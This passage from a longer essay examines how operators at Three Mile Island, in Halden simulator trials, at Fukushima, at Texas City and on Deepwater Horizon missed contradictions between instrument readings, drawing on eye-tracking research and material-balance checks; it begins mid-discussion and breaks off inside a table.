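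This is weak evidence about control rooms. The observers had to catch single needles passing a limit, so they had no particular reason to look for a relation between dials, and the relation was artificial. Senders and colleagues expected pilots, who know how an aircraft's instruments are physically connected, to use those connections in choosing which instrument to look at next. The correlation also never broke during the experiment. Even so, an observer who hasn't noticed that two dials normally agree is unlikely to be surprised when they disagree.

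### What operators do in working control rooms

Field studies found that nuclear operators are much busier than the person the dial experiments suggest, who waits at a quiet panel for something to change. *'Finishing the Interface Design'* describes research Roth did with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns at two Canadian plants, an older one with hard-wired instruments and a newer one with somewhat more computer displays. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total.

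*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) concluded that monitoring is closer to solving problems than to keeping watch. According to the paper, the hard part is recognizing and following up the changes that matter while much else is changing. Operators rarely have to pick out a subtle abnormal sign against a still background. Alarms add to the clutter, and Afzal and colleagues cite Mumaw's research as finding that more than half of the alarms were redundant.

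A gauge can move often without giving an operator useful information, which is a problem for a model that bases attention on the rate of change. If a level normally rises and falls, an experienced operator may be right to ignore most of its movement. A slight, steady fall in a reading that is usually stable may deserve far more attention. SEEV can account for this if expectancy means the chance of learning something useful, but the modeller then has to know what the operator knows, and can't just count how often the needle moves.

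The operators also changed the control room to suit themselves, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes, made important information stand out, created information that the designers had not provided, and used the equipment to help them remember things. For example, an operator filling a tank could set an adjustable alarm slightly below the target level. The alarm, designed as a warning, would then remind the operator that the job was nearly finished.

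Habits like these could help with coupled deviations. An operator who puts the level and pressure trends on one screen can easily see when they diverge. But operators can also hide a relation when they filter out changes they consider meaningless. If one operator dismisses a small drop in pressure as noise and another dismisses a small rise in level, each may be right about the single reading, and the crew may still miss the leak. Observation and interviews can show that operators have these habits, but not how many faults the habits help them catch.

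*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* extended the work to a more automated plant with more computer displays, where researchers observed 11 operators for about 88 hours. These operators managed their workload to keep it within what they could handle, and they needed to know more about the interface than operators in hard-wired control rooms did. Operators at a fixed panel have to add to what the designers gave them, while those at a computer workstation have to narrow many possible displays down to the few that suit the situation. A second gauge that isn't on the screen can't catch the operator's attention, so the operator has to think of it, remember where to find it and call it up. Whether the operator checks it therefore depends even more on already having some idea of what might be wrong.

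### Eye movements during disturbances

Afzal and colleagues summarize a study by Bhavsar and colleagues that compared the eye movements of people who succeeded and failed at controlling disturbances in a process plant. During normal operation, the two groups' gaze was similarly spread out. In what the researchers call the execution phase, when a person has identified the problem and is correcting it, successful participants moved their gaze between areas significantly less and concentrated on the relevant readings. The summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable the comparison is.

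Operators who have found the cause know which gauge will show whether their correction is working, so their narrow gaze may result from a good diagnosis rather than lead to one. The finding therefore doesn't show that operators should look around less. In an experiment by Amazu and colleagues, students who opened more of the plant's displays failed less often, which suggests that a wide search helps. Both findings could be true if good operators search widely until they have an explanation and then concentrate on a few readings, although neither study establishes this.

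Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, built a program to imitate an operator and compared it with ten people who completed 110 tasks on a simulated plant. The plant had 11 process variables. Each disturbance set off an alarm and had to be brought under control within two minutes. The program used 48 if–then rules to decide what to look at and which valves to move. Balaji and colleagues found that its gaze was similar to the participants' and concluded that its cognitive abilities were comparable to theirs.

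That conclusion goes too far. The program stores a disturbance as the name of one variable and whether that variable is too high or too low, so it can't record that two variables within their limits have stopped moving together. If such a program can scan a control panel much as people do, then a human-like scanning pattern doesn't prove that anyone has understood how the readings relate.

Eye-tracking research generally relies on the eye-mind assumption, that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. Eisma adopts this assumption and reports that eye movements in the repeated dial experiment predicted performance significantly better than a standard questionnaire that tests people's awareness of the situation. But even if the assumption is completely true, gaze only shows which reading an operator is thinking about. An operator who looks at the level and then at the pressure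 may be comparing them or checking each against its own limit, and the eye movements could be identical in both cases.

Frequent looks back and forth between two gauges don't prove that an operator is comparing them. Senders and colleagues show that many such transitions occur by chance when operators look at both gauges often. If one gauge gets 40 per cent of all looks and another gets 30 per cent, random scanning would make 24 per cent of transitions run between them (2 × 0.4 × 0.3). A researcher therefore needs to find clearly more than that before treating the transitions as a sign of comparison, and even then the operator might be looking between the gauges only because they are next to each other.

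People can look at indicators often without combining the readings. During about 12 minutes of recording, the observers looked at the two correlated dials more than 400 times each on average, but four out of five still didn't know that the needles were related.

Eye trackers can also miss comparisons that people make. An operator may notice a flashing light from the corner of their eye or remember a reading from a minute earlier. A supervisor who hears two operators call out their readings may spot a contradiction without looking at either gauge.

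## Missing and false indicators at Three Mile Island and in simulators

Contradictory readings are hardest to resolve when an instrument is wrong, because the crew has to decide which reading to disbelieve. At Three Mile Island, a panel light led the crew to think a relief valve was shut while the valve drained cooling water from the reactor for more than two hours. Experimenters in Norway later gave licensed crews a similar problem on a simulator. The valve leaked in every run, but its indicator read "closed" for half the crews and "open" for the others.

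### The first hours at Three Mile Island

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential Kemeny Commission, reconstructed the accident. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The primary circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. Within about eight seconds, the relief valve had opened and the reactor had shut down. The pressure then fell, and the control system cut the power that held the valve open. The valve's light on the panel went out, but the valve was stuck open.

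Emergency injection started automatically after two minutes. About two and a half minutes later, with the pressurizer level rising quickly, the operators stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other. Water in the reactor began to boil about a minute after that, and from then on the level gauge no longer indicated how much water the reactor held.

| Indicator | What it showed | How the crew read it | What it meant |
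|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light | Off | The valve is shut | The valve's opening mechanism has no power |
| Pressure | Fell to about 1,600 psi in two minutes and stayed low | Puzzling, but less urgent than the level | The circuit is losing steam or water |
| Pressurizer level | Rose to the top of the scale | The circuit is too full | Steam elsewhere is pushing water into the tank |
| Discharge pipe temperature | Up to 285°F (141°C) | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening | Steam is still flowing through the valve |
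| Drain tank | Pressure rose until a safety disc burst after about 15 minutes | Not a sign of a continuing leak | The tank is receiving far more steam than a brief opening would supply |
| Containment sump | High-water alarm after about 11 minutes | No connection with the relief valve | Water from the circuit is collecting on the floor of the reactor building |

An open relief valve would explain every row except the first. The crew would have had to disbelieve one light to conclude that the valve was open. Instead, they trusted the light and found separate reasons for the other readings, some of them quite good. The plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F (93°C) in the discharge pipe as a sign of an open valve, but one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually near that temperature. The relief valve had also just opened, and the shift supervisor expected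 the pipe to take a while to cool. He later remembered readings of about 230°F, well below the recorded peak.

The explanations became less plausible as time passed. A pipe holding only leftover heat should cool, and a drain tank that received one short burst of steam should not keep filling. The crew could have tested the "leftover heat" explanation by checking every few minutes whether the pipe's temperature was falling.

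The diagnosis was harder than it looks in the table, because the operators saw these readings at different times and on different panels. The drain tank gauges were behind the main control panel, out of sight from the operators' usual positions. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The crew also had to deal with a second fault. Somebody had left valves shut in the auxiliary feedwater lines, and it took an operator eight minutes to discover this and open them.

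The leak ended after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when the operators closed the block valve. In one account the commission heard, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it; in the other, the crew tried it because they could think of nothing else to do. If the first account is right, it helped that the supervisor had not spent two hours believing the relief valve was shut.

### Why the crew trusted the light and the level

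The light came on when the control system powered the solenoid, the electromagnet that opens the relief valve. It went out when the system cut the power, whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The plant's owner had added the light after a 1978 event in which the valve opened and the control room had no indication of it.

A command light is useful when the command is in doubt, but it gives no independent evidence about the valve. The light and the control system shared one signal, so the light would match the command even when the valve did not move. A switch on the valve's stem would have been better, though a switch can also fail. Temperature and pressure downstream of the valve provide a different kind of evidence because they depend on whether steam is passing through.

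The operators' training explains why they acted on the level rather than the pressure. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water, which operators call "going solid". This rule is sensible during normal operation because steam is compressible and cushions changes in pressure. Without steam, adding a little water can raise the pressure sharply and damage the circuit.

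The reactor had no gauge for the water level in the vessel, so the pressurizer level was the most direct indication the operators had. They had also had no chance to practise with the misleading combination of rising pressurizer level and falling pressure, because the manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce it, according to the Kemeny Commission.

That combination had already occurred at a real plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio from the same manufacturer, and the operators also reduced the injection when they saw the level rise. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the fuel was undamaged. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

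This history makes it hard to blame the accident on inattention. The operators were watching the level closely and responded as they had learned to. After the accident, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms before identifying the cause. The Norwegian experiment tested crews who used procedures of this newer kind.

### A tube rupture without its radiation alarms

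The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, ran the experiment between October and December 2006. Researchers used the results to test methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which engineers use to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task. Without seeing the results, teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes the steam generator part of the experiment crew by crew.

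Fourteen crews took part, each with a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assisting reactor operator. All the crew members were licensed and came from the same plant, and those who reported their experience had worked there for an average of 21 years. They received about eight hours of preparation because the simulator had screens instead of the wall panels in their own control rooms. The crews worked without their usual turbine operator, and an expert played the field operators by telephone.

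Every crew dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube twice. In the base version, radioactive primary water leaked into one of three steam generators and set off radiation alarms on the secondary side almost at once. Pressurizer level and pressure fell, the water level in the damaged generator rose, and the pumps that top up the primary circuit worked harder. The crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it by closing off its steam outlets and feedwater. At one step in the first emergency procedure, the crew checks for radiation and, if there is any, goes to the tube rupture procedure.

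In the complex version, a large steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment as the tube. Valves then closed automatically to isolate the steam lines, as they should, and the experimenters disabled the radiation indicators that would still have worked. The tube rupture was masked both because the broken steam pipe explained many of the early changes and because the rupture's most distinctive sign was missing. The main clue left was the water level in one steam generator, which rose relative to the levels in the other two.

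| | Base version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Average time to isolate | 16 min 10 s | 26 min 54 s |
| Range | 10 min 23 s to 21 min 52 s | 19 min 59 s to 45 min 27 s |
| Crews counted as failing | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

A second crew exceeded the base limit, but Bye and colleagues did not count this as a failure because the crew had correctly started with another procedure for small leaks. The NRC's overview of the project, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), lists no failures for the base version in its summary but one in its table of results.

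The number of failures depends heavily on the time limit. In the complex version, 13 crews would have failed under the base limit of 20 minutes, but only three under a limit of 30 minutes. The crews' times are better evidence than the number of failures. All 14 crews were slower in the complex version, by nearly 11 minutes on average, though all of them eventually isolated the right generator. The broken steam pipe also gave the crews more to do, so the experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from the missing radiation signs.

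Most crews identified the rupture from the plant's condition, chiefly the rising level, rather than through the procedure. Some had noticed the diverging level when they first reached the radiation step, but carried on because the step covered only radiation and there was none. Several crews saw the primary pressure falling, attributed it to cooling by the feedwater, and moved on to the procedure for stopping emergency injection, even though that step required stable or rising pressure. They had read the gauge correctly but discounted the reading, much as the supervisor at Three Mile Island discounted the hot pipe.

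Splitting the work between operators caused other misses. At one step, crews had to check that they could control the water level in each generator. In one crew, the assisting operator checked the two undamaged generators and reported that he had control. The reactor operator went on reading without asking which ones he had checked. In another crew, the assisting operator mentioned something odd about one generator's level. Ten seconds later, the reactor operator read the instruction for an uncontrolled rise in level, but nobody connected it to that remark.

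### The same leak with two different valve indications

The valve test came later in the complex version. To slow the leak through the broken tube, a crew has to lower the primary pressure to that of the damaged steam generator. A pump failure had weakened the pressurizer spray, so the crews opened a relief valve to lower the pressure and then ordered it shut. The valve stayed partly open and let through about 6 per cent of its full flow. Seven crews saw an indicator that read "open", and seven saw one that read "closed". A crew succeeded if it ordered the block valve shut within five minutes.

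| Valve indicator | Succeeded | Time until the order to close the block valve |
|---|---|---|
| "Open" | 7 of 7 | 13 seconds to 2 min 58 s, average 50 seconds |
| "Closed" | 0 of 7 | 5 min 53 s, 18 min 20 s, 23 min 24 s and 33 min 8 s; three crews never gave it |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If the indicator had made no difference and seven of the 14 crews would have failed anyway, the probability that all seven would be in the "closed" group was 1 in 3,432. The crews who got the accurate indicator don't seem to have been better, either. Five of the seven crews who saw "open" had just missed the time limit for isolating the steam generator, compared with two of the seven who saw "closed". The "open" group had also taken about four minutes longer on average to isolate it.

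Five of the crews who saw "open" closed the block valve without any discussion. According to Bye and colleagues, the leak was too small to show clearly in the pressure, so the crews couldn't have used the pressure to confirm it. They acted on the valve indicator alone, as the other group did. They had been trained to close the block valve whenever a relief valve fails to shut, and a mistake would have done little harm.

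For the crews who saw "closed", the next step in the procedure was meant to catch this fault. It told them to check whether the primary pressure was increasing and, if it was not, directed them to the relief tank, which receives the discharged steam. After a relief valve closes properly, the pressure should recover quickly. Emergency injection was still making up for most of the leak, however, so for most crews the pressure rose slowly or held steady. A crew that compared the direction of the reading with the wording of the step could carry on, because only the speed of the rise was wrong and the procedure gave no rate. Two crews missed the step.

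The relief tank was little immediate help. Its alarm always sounds when a crew uses the relief valve, so the operators had reason to expect it, and it had cleared by this time. Someone would have had to call up the tank's level and pressure deliberately, which Bye and colleagues think was very unlikely within five minutes. They say the crews had no obvious reason to investigate. The seven failures are therefore partly a product of the design. They show that a false indicator can remove the reason to look for other evidence, but reveal much less about how careful these operators were.

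The period after the time limit is more informative. The crews went on to stop most of the emergency injection, which had been hiding the leak. The pressure then began to fall, and the relief tank's temperature and level continued to rise. The crews responded quite differently:

- One crew had seen the pressure falling from the start, because its reactor operator was also using the pressurizer spray. He ordered the block valve shut 53 seconds after the limit, without telling his colleagues.
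- Three crews recognized fairly early that the primary circuit was leaking. One of them blamed the spray at first, then noticed the relief tank and closed the valve after 23 minutes. The other two never closed it, but moved to the right procedure for a tube rupture combined with a loss of coolant.
- Two crews first looked for a cause on the secondary side and only later turned to the relief tank.
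- One crew never understood that it had a problem with the valve.

The last crew had the same pair of readings as the operators at Three Mile Island: pressurizer level was rising while pressure was falling. The level was rising because water was flowing back through the broken tube and the pumps were adding more. The crew did not notice the falling pressure and was reassured by the level, so it did not restart injection. Forty minutes into the leak, the reactor operator suggested changing procedure. The supervisor apparently misread an "or" in the instructions and decided that an adequate pressurizer level was enough reason to stay in the current one.

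In another crew, the supervisor had evidence from the temperature behind the relief valve, the rising pressurizer level and the full relief tank, but believed that the plant only needed more cooling. He did not act on the reactor operator's proposal to restart injection. The crew understood the fault about half an hour after the leak began. In both crews, the supervisor decided against a useful step that the reactor operator had suggested.

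The Halden crews faced a tiny simulated leak and a far stricter test. At Three Mile Island, the valve was stuck much further open, and the crew had older procedures and a control room full of alarms. In both cases, an indication was false and operators explained the other readings to fit it.

### Two false level gauges out of three

The same crews faced false gauge readings in another scenario, which began with the loss of all feedwater. The water in the three steam generators gradually boiled away, and the crews had to switch to a last-resort method called bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. Operators start the emergency injection pumps and open the pressurizer's relief valves, so that cold water enters the circuit and carries heat out through the valves. Under the procedure, the crews had to start when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12 per cent, or earlier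 if the primary pressure rose too high.

In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stopped slightly above 12 per cent while the real levels kept falling to zero, so the screen would never show two levels below 12 per cent. Each level was believable on its own, but the crews could still have found the fault by comparing the readings. No generator was receiving water, yet only one was emptying, and the other two had apparently stopped emptying for no reason.

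The experimenters could analyse only ten crews because of simulator problems. All ten started bleed and feed in time in the base version, but seven started it too late in the complex version. According to the NRC, two of the other three succeeded only because they had unintentionally raised the primary pressure to the other condition for starting it. The third crew worked out that the gauges were wrong. Its reactor operator noticed the odd levels and persuaded the supervisor to act when the real level was down to 3 per cent.

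The seven late crews missed the fault in different ways. Three read the current values without displaying the trends, so they had little chance of noticing that two trend lines had gone flat. Two displayed the trends but were too absorbed in trying to restore the water supply to think about them. The remaining two suspected the gauges but still gave priority to restoring the supply, which the scenario had made impossible. In one of these crews, the operators thought the levels were wrong and the supervisor disagreed. A better trend display might have helped the first three crews, but probably not the two that already suspected the gauges.

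The NRC could not separate the effect of the false gauges from that of the competing task. The crews were also one operator short, so the assisting operator had extra work when he would normally have been watching the levels. At their own plant, they practised this kind of accident only once every six years. These conditions probably made the result worse, though crews in real emergencies can also be overloaded and out of practice.

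*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a later American study, describes a scenario in which four crews faced a false flow reading. After the main feedwater failed, one auxiliary pump started and its meter showed full flow, but a valve left in the wrong position diverted the water before it reached the steam generators. The control room did not show that valve's position. The crews had to conclude that the water was not arriving from the falling steam generator levels, which contradicted the flow meter.

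In this scenario, the plant's computer used the same flow reading to judge whether the reactor had enough cooling. Because that reading showed full flow, the computer did not display its most serious warning. A summary display can hide a contradiction this way if it relies on a false indicator and ignores the readings that disagree with it. Two displays that agree because they share a sensor should count as one piece of evidence.

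### A false water level at Fukushima

During the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, operators got a false water-level reading. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off nearly all power at Unit 1, including power to its instruments. That evening, workers connected batteries to the water-level gauge, and at about 9.20 p.m. it showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later calculated that the fuel had been uncovered since about 6 p.m. and had started to be damaged within the next hour.

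The gauge compared two columns of water. One was a reference column, which should always stay full, and the other stood at the same level as the water in the reactor. The smaller the pressure difference between them, the higher the reading. As the accident heated the building around the reactor vessel, water in the reference column boiled away and the difference shrank. The gauge therefore read high, which made the reactor look safe even though it was emptying.

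Radiation readings contradicted the water level reading. Workers had turned back from the reactor building before 6 p.m. because their instrument showed high radiation, and by 11 p.m. radiation was above normal in the turbine building next door. Fuel that is safely under water should not release much radioactivity into neighbouring buildings. But the managers in the emergency centre believed that a backup cooling system was working, and the water level reading was consistent with that belief.

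The managers changed their view after seeing a third indicator. Shortly before midnight, workers restored power to a pressure gauge for the containment, the steel structure around the reactor. It showed about 600 kilopascals, more than the design pressure. The managers then began preparing to release steam from the containment. In May, workers recalibrated the water-level gauge and found that the water was at least five metres below the top of the fuel.

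Comparing this crew directly with those at Halden would be unfair, because this crew was working in the dark, during aftershocks, with most of its instruments dead, and got the level, radiation and pressure readings hours apart. Even so, the level and radiation readings already contradicted each other before the pressure reading came in. A crew that has just got a gauge working again after a severe accident has good reason to ask whether it still measures what it was built to measure, particularly when the first value is reassuring.

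### How well analysts predicted the failures

The Halden study included some tasks difficult enough that many crews were likely to fail, so its failure counts don't estimate how often crews fail in real plants. *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods* (Dang, Bye and colleagues, 2007) explains that operators are normally so reliable that a few simulator runs would otherwise have produced hardly any failures.

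Some of the time limits were based on what instructors expected of a well-trained crew, not on when the reactor would be harmed. The NRC acknowledges that this could make the definitions of failure "somewhat artificial". *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* adds that some crews who failed by these definitions later completed the task and brought the event under control. The choice of limit matters most for the counts in a single condition and less for the valve test, where both groups had the same limit and one took seconds while the other took many minutes.

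Thirteen teams of analysts made the predictions using a variety of methods. Many underestimated the chance of failure on the two hardest tube rupture tasks: closing the block valve when the indicator read "closed", and isolating the ruptured generator without radiation signs. Even after the NRC excluded the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the remaining estimates differed by a factor of up to about 100. No method was consistently conservative, so a plant could not avoid underestimating the chance of failure simply by choosing a particular method.

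The NRC gives two main reasons for the analysts' optimism. Some analysts assumed that a crew diagnoses the problem only once, when it picks a procedure, and then only has to follow that procedure. In the valve test, however, the crews were already following the right procedure and still had to judge whether a slow rise in pressure was normal. Other analysts correctly described what would make a task hard but did not raise their estimates of the chance of failure accordingly.

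With only 14 crews, the data can reveal large errors of this kind but not small ones. The NRC calculated that when all 14 crews completed a task, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 13 per cent, so estimates for the easy tasks were nearly impossible to prove wrong. Seven failures in seven attempts are much stronger evidence against a low estimate.

The analysts were instead too pessimistic about recovery. In the scenario with two false level gauges, most analysis teams assumed that a crew that had missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second, which came 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. All seven late crews met it, one with only a minute to spare. By then the screens showed three flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to recognize. For some crews, a pump had also stopped, which ended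 their futile attempt to restore the water supply.

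## Inflow and outflow left uncompared at Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

An operator can find some contradictions between indicators with nothing more than subtraction. Liquid that enters a vessel either leaves it or stays there, and engineers call this rule the material balance:

accumulation = inflow − outflow

Over a period Δt, with M for the mass in the vessel and F for the flows, it becomes

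M₂ − M₁ = (F_in − F_out) × Δt

The right-hand side comes from flow meters and the left-hand side from a level gauge, so a crew can check one against the other. If they differ by more than the meters' normal error, an instrument is wrong or liquid is moving by a route that nobody is measuring. The balance gives only the change in contents, so to find the actual level, the crew also has to know how full the vessel was at the start.

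### A tower that filled for three hours

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separates a hydrocarbon liquid called raffinate into light and heavy parts. They pumped liquid in for about three hours with the outlet valve shut. The tower overflowed into its relief system and then out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the events in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

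At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels (42 gallons each) a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false. The operator had closed the valve himself, and CSB concluded that probably nothing was flowing out. The tower held about 154,800 gallons when full, or roughly 911 gallons per foot of height.

- **With the true outflow of zero**, the tower gained 35,000 gallons an hour, so the level rose about 38 feet an hour.
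- **With the false outflow of 4,100 barrels a day**, the calculated gain is about 27,800 gallons an hour, or 31 feet an hour.

Anyone who subtracted outflow from inflow could therefore have seen the problem despite the faulty flow meter. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Liquid rising at 31 feet an hour would cross that span in about ten minutes, but the transmitter showed the level falling slowly for three hours.

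| Time | Transmitter reading | Height it implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12.42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter measured the liquid's upward force on a submerged float. Once the float is completely covered, adding liquid doesn't change that force, but heating the liquid reduces it by making the liquid less dense. The reading therefore fell as the tower warmed. Technicians had also calibrated the instrument for a liquid of the wrong density, so it read below 100 per cent even with the float far under the surface.

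The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, and he knew from experience that it also dropped when the pumps started and liquid filled the connected equipment. The night shift had already filled that equipment, but he told investigators he had not known this. Even if the equipment had been empty, the displayed flows implied a surplus of more than 80,000 gallons over three hours, over half the volume of the tower.

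Meter error and thermal expansion limit what a material balance can show. A meter error of 4,100 barrels a day adds eight feet an hour to the error in the calculated level, so a crew can use the balance to detect a large mismatch between inflow and outflow but not to track the exact level for a whole morning. CSB calculated that the liquid in the tower would have stood at 143 feet if cold, and that thermal expansion raised it to 161. The operator finally opened the outlet in stages from 12.42 p.m., and by 1.04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering. The level kept rising because the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which made the tower's contents expand. In the last ten minutes before the tower overflowed, a material balance would have shown it emptying.

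### Two screens and three silent safeguards

The Texas City control system showed the inflow and outflow on different pages, and no page calculated the difference. In 1997, after the Milford Haven explosion, HSE had recommended overview screens with material balances. The Texas City operator could choose what to show in 16 windows, so he could probably have put the two pages side by side, but neither the start-up procedure nor his training included instructions to calculate a balance.

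The operator could have worked out that the tower was filling without either flow reading, because he knew that feed was going in and told investigators he knew the outlet valve was shut. But he believed the tower was safe as long as the level stayed within the transmitter's range, and the transmitter kept showing a level within that range.

One high-level alarm did work. It sounded at 3.09 a.m., when the transmitter reading passed 72 per cent, and stayed on until the explosion. Operators deliberately filled the tower past this point because too low a level could shut down and damage the furnace, so the alarm gave them little new information. Over 19 start-ups in five years, the level had passed this limit 65 times, and the alarm had been on for more than 50 hours in total.

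Three other safeguards gave no warning:

- A separate high-level switch should have tripped at 7.9 feet, but worn parts had jammed it. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Nobody on the crew knew its set point, so nobody noticed that it should have sounded during the night.
- Residue had made the tower's sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, unreadable for several years.
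- The high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow had a damaged float. When the tower's pressure spiked at 1.14 p.m., the operator announced over the radio that this alarm had not sounded, and the crew went on looking for trapped gas or some other cause of high pressure.

A silent alarm indicates normal conditions only if the alarm works, and a supervisor had stopped the technicians' alarm checks the day before to save time.

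The crew had another chance to notice the rising liquid at 12.41 p.m., when the pressure reached 33 psig because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. They blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups, and opened a vent. The pressure fell, which would have made their explanation look right.

### Handover, staffing and fatigue

The night operator who filled the tower left about an hour before his shift ended. The colleague who briefed the day operator had not done the filling and could add little to a one-line log entry about having "brought in some raff". The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and had no handover. Then a hurried conversation about full storage tanks left the day operator believing that heavy raffinate should stay in the tower, while the outside operators thought the instruction concerned light raffinate.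 The day operator shut the outlet deliberately because of this mistaken belief, so the closed valve didn't look to him like a fault.

The board operator was running three process units alone. BP estimated that routine work on them took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting start-ups. The one supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10.47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. BP's reviews had recommended a second board operator for start-ups since 1999, and a second operator might have asked where the liquid was going.

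The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night. CSB concludes that fatigue probably contributed, partly because the crew kept treating the pressure without asking what was causing it. His schedule and research on sleep make this a reasonable inference, but nobody measured his alertness, and rested people fixate too, as the Halden crews did in the simulator. The missing handover is easier to connect to the error, because it deprived him of a specific fact that contradicted his explanation. Investigators rejected distraction as a cause because phone calls were few and short, and the decisions that overfilled the tower came before a safety meeting in the control room.

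### Two pressures that should have matched

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig, was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They were about to replace the heavy drilling mud in the upper part of the well with seawater. The weight of the mud helped keep oil and gas in the rock, so the crew first had to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold without it.

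The Deepwater Horizon crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, releases any remaining pressure at the top, and waits. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. The crew could read the pressure through the drill pipe or through the kill line, a narrower pipe to the valves on the seabed. Both led to the same body of fluid, so the two readings should have matched if both pipes held the same liquid. The drill pipe read about 1,400 psi, and the kill line read zero.

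emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010), a blog post quoting from a congressional hearing, has a BP executive acknowledging that such a difference could signal an influx of gas. The crew had noticed the mismatch and discussed it. They settled on what they called a bladder effect: heavy mud above a closed rubber seal was supposedly pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below. They then relied on the kill line, and shortly before 8 p.m. they accepted the test as a success.

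The explanation accounted for only one of the two readings. Pressure transmitted through the seal would have acted on the fluid that both pipes shared, so the kill line should have shown it too. A leaking well and a blocked kill line would together explain both readings. *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, Oil & Gas Journal's summary of the presidential commission's findings, reports that a thick fluid used to separate the mud from the seawater may have clogged the line. In that case the zero reading was false, like the closed-valve light at Three Mile Island, and the work continued because of it.

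The crew had little to check their judgement against. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the industry and the regulator had no standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had no internal one. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a release from the chief counsel's law firm, Bartlit Beck, calls the explanations that BP's supervisors accepted "facially implausible". It also reports that one supervisor was still defending the bladder effect in a message to senior engineers less than a week after the blowout. He may have been defending himself, but the message suggests that he believed it. The National Academies trace the accident to the decision to go ahead despite repeated tests indicating that the cement had not formed an effective barrier.

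### Pressure and return flow after the test

The crew resumed pumping seawater just after 8 p.m. A full well cannot accumulate liquid, so its material balance is simpler than a tower's. Any liquid that comes out beyond what the pumps send down has come from the rock, and drillers call this inflow a kick. *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* (Raza, Kiran and colleagues, 2023) lists flow and the level in the mud pits, the tanks that hold returning mud, as the primary indicators of a kick. A driller has to follow both alongside gauges for torque, load and rotation.

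Several signs appeared within half an hour:

- **From about 9.01 to 9.08 p.m.** the drill-pipe pressure crept up from 1,250 to 1,350 psi while the pumps ran at a constant rate. It should have been falling, since light seawater was replacing heavy mud. The return flow increased at around the same time.
- **From 9.08 p.m.** the pumps were off for a check on the returning fluid. The pressure rose from about 1,017 to 1,263 psi in less than six minutes, although nothing was being pumped into the well.
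- **At about 9.30 p.m.** the crew stopped the pumps again and discussed an odd difference in pressure. Mud reached the rig floor some ten minutes later, and gas exploded at about 9.49. Eleven people died.

Other routine jobs going on at the same time combined to spoil the flow comparison, the driller's best material balance, just when he needed it. At about 9 p.m. the crew was emptying a small tank into the return line, which offered an innocent explanation for the higher return flow. They were also moving mud between pits, so a rising pit level did not necessarily mean a kick. After the 9.08 check they sent the returning fluid overboard by a route that bypassed one of the flow meters.

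The drill-pipe pressure didn't depend on the pits, and its rise with the pumps off was probably the clearest sign that evening. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), the work of an interested party, concludes that hydrocarbons entered the well undetected. The instruments recorded the signs, but the crew did not recognize them in time. The men at the drilling controls died, so nobody can ask them which readings they saw or how they interpreted them.

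### Where each crew lost the deviation

Both accidents involve all four ways of missing a coupled deviation, though the evidence for some entries is thin.

| Way of missing | Texas City | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator unread | Unreadable sight glass; possibly one of the flow pages | Possibly the drill-pipe pressure with the pumps off |
| Readings not combined | Feed on and outlet shut, but no conclusion that the tower was filling | Pressure rising at a constant pump rate |
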